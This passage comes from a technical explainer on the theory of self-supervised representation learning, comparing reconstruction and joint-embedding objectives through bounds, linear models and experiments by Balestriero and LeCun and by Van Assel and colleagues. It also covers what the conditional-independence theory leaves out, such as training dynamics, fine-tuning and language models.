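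Balestriero and LeCun do not cite the conditional-independence theory, but its bound shows why their finding matters. Suppose that X2 has a total variance of 1 and that a label of 1 or −1 shifts X2 by 0.1 or −0.1 along a single direction. A linear layer that recovers the label needs a weight of 10, which multiplies squared errors by 100. A network that has learned everything about X2 except this direction comes within 0.01 of the best possible reconstruction error, but a linear layer still cannot recover the label. In the bound, β is 0.1 and ε_pre² is up to 0.01, so the term ε_pre²/β² can be as large as 1.

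Experiments with deep networks show the same ambiguity. Balestriero and LeCun found that autoencoders with the same reconstruction error on a ten-class set of photographs could range in classification accuracy from 50% to almost 90%. They produced the more accurate ones by adding a classification loss during training, which barely changed the reconstructions.

This criticism applies most directly to autoencoders that reconstruct the whole image. When the model predicts a hidden part from a visible one, the ideal representation averages out detail that can't be predicted from the visible part and keeps only detail that the two parts share. Balestriero and LeCun found that masking can bring reconstruction closer to classification, although the benefit depends on the data and on the size of the masked patches. For simple images without a background, masking was mostly harmful. They also proved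 that in a linear model, adding Gaussian noise to the input and reconstructing the clean image makes no difference to the downstream task, because the noise weakens every direction but leaves their order of importance unchanged.

*Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared reconstruction with joint-embedding methods, which train a model to give matching outputs for two augmented copies of an input. Its joint-embedding objective, like the nonlinear canonical correlation analysis above, minimizes a squared difference under a constraint on the outputs, but it applies the same function to both copies. In the paper's linear model, some features of the data matter for the label and the others are noise. The augmentations add more noise of the same kind, with a² times the variance of the noise in the data.

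The simplest case has no other augmentations. With unlimited data, reconstruction then keeps the useful features and discards the noise only if a² > N/v − 1, where v is the variance of the weakest useful feature and N is the variance of the noise. Joint embedding needs only a² > 0. If the noise has five times the variance of the weakest useful feature, reconstruction requires augmentations with more than four times the noise already in the data. If N is smaller than v, reconstruction has the advantage because it needs no augmentation.

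The constraint explains the difference because it rescales every feature to the same variance. Joint embedding therefore ranks features by how little augmentation changes them, regardless of their size. For the same reason, the bound for nonlinear canonical correlation analysis contains α and λk but no β. Lee and colleagues added this extension to address correlated views, but it also avoids much of the problem of irrelevant detail.

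Van Assel and colleagues tested the prediction on deep networks by corrupting photographs with pixelation, noise and blur. From the mildest to the most severe corruption, a linear classifier on a masked autoencoder lost an average of 25% of its initial accuracy, compared with about 10% for DINO and 12% for BYOL, which are both joint-embedding methods. This supports the linear analysis but doesn't show that the objectives caused the difference, because the models also differed in other ways, including BYOL's use of another type of network.

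### How much of pretraining the theory covers

Lee and colleagues describe approximate conditional independence as only a sufficient condition for a useful pretext task and leave other mechanisms to future work. *Contextures* (2025) takes a more general starting point and argues that representations are learned from the association between an input and a "context variable", of which X2 is one example. It describes the association by a joint distribution and two spaces of functions, one for the input and one for the context, as the analysis of maximal correlations does. It keeps the idea that the dependence between two observed quantities determines the representation, but does not require a label to explain this dependence.

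The 2021 result does not cover training. ε_pre is a given number in the bound, and the theory does not describe how a network reaches it or which parts of X2 the network learns first. The autoencoder experiments suggest that this order matters a great deal, since a network that stops training early may not have learned the directions that the label depends on.

The theory also leaves out fine-tuning. The theorem keeps the representation fixed, so no number of labels can remove the terms with ε_CI and ε_pre. Lee and colleagues suggest that removing them may require adjusting the representation. Fine-tuning can have a large effect in practice. Balestriero and LeCun cite an increase from 70% to 84% on ImageNet from fine-tuning a masked autoencoder instead of keeping it fixed.

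Language models partly fit the framework. If X1 is the text so far and X2 is the next word, coded as a list of zeros and a single one, then the ideal representation is the list of next-word probabilities. Under conditional independence, the probability of a label such as "positive review" would be a linear function of that list. But the next word depends on grammar, names and much else besides the label, and latent variables would have to account for all of it. The main theorem allows at most d2 combinations of label and latent values. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and two labels, that leaves at most 25,000 latent values, and any dependence they don't capture adds to ε_CI.

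People also use language models without fitting a linear layer, by describing a task in the prompt and having the model write the answer. The theorem gives how many labelled examples are enough to find the matrix W, so it doesn't apply when there is no W to find. It also doesn't explain how a model learns to follow a description of a task, or why a few examples in the prompt can improve its answers while its weights stay the same.
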